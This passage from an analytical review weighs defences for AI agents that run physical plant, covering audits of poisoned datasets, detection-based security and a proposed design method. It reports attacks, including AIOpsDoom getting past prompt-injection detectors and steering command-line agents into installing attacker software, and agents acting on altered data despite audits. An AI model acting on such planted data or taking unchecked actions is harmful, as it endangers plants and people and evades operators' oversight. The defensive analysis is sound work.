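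The zero result from 150 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. It counts only reports that gave the false finding without a warning, and agents still used the altered data in 40% of runs. A warning lets readers of a research report look again, but it does little good in a log if the agent has already opened a valve. An audit that flagged every dataset would also score zero, so operators need to know how often an audit flags genuine data before they rely on it.

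The adversary in these tests altered one dataset per topic and no other sources. An adversary who published several matching datasets, or controlled both the tank's level and flow readings, would weaken the comparison between sources. The audit also relies on the same kind of model that the adversary is trying to mislead. A signature check run by ordinary software gives the same result regardless of the accompanying text.

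### Should a clean result authorise action?

Hatami and colleagues argue that security based mainly on detection is fundamentally insufficient for AI agents that control physical equipment. They think an agent shouldn't be allowed to act just because a detector finds nothing wrong. They want designers to plan for a system's whole life and to base trust on provenance and physical evidence.

Part of their argument is about timing and needs no experiment, as the 4-millisecond relay showed. MCP can make the problem worse, because each tool call adds a delay. They also cite research showing that detectors trained on fake images from older generators do worse on images from newer ones. That is good evidence that image detectors go out of date, but the same decline may not occur with sensors, because pressure readings have physical limits that a face in a video doesn't.

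The main worked example in Hatami and colleagues' survey, the mains-frequency check ANCHOR-Grid, is weaker evidence. They describe it as based on a real smart-grid deployment, but the 2025 tests used a simulated microgrid. The survey is also a preprint, and they plan to submit a substantially revised version for peer review.

The recommended six-phase design method, SENTINEL, goes further than this evidence. Designers first establish how quickly the plant must respond, what computing power it has, which outside services its agents trust and what consequences a failure could have. They then rank the threats, choose defences, plan how to test them and keep adapting them. This order is sensible, and starting with the deadline would rule out defences that are too slow. But a single case study can show only that designers can follow the method, not that it makes plants safer than another method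 would.

The central claim has better support from other work. The grid research shows that consistent forgeries can leave the residual unchanged, AIOpsDoom got past tools built to detect prompt injection, and even the five-part audit missed the altered data in 23% of runs. In each case, the absence of an alarm didn't mean the data was true. The same objection applies to the alternatives Hatami and colleagues prefer. An adversary can measure the mains frequency live, and a compromised gateway can sign a false level, so a valid signature shouldn't authorise action by itself either.

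Limiting an agent's authority is harder than limiting a pump's. An operator can cap the water a pump adds between checks at 2 cubic metres, but an agent with command-line access, like those in the AIOpsDoom tests, can install an attacker's software with one command. Bilal and colleagues recommend giving agents narrow, task-specific tools instead, with a way to undo each change. They found no operational agent that anyone had tested through the full sequence of proposing a change, having it independently checked, carrying it out and reversing it.
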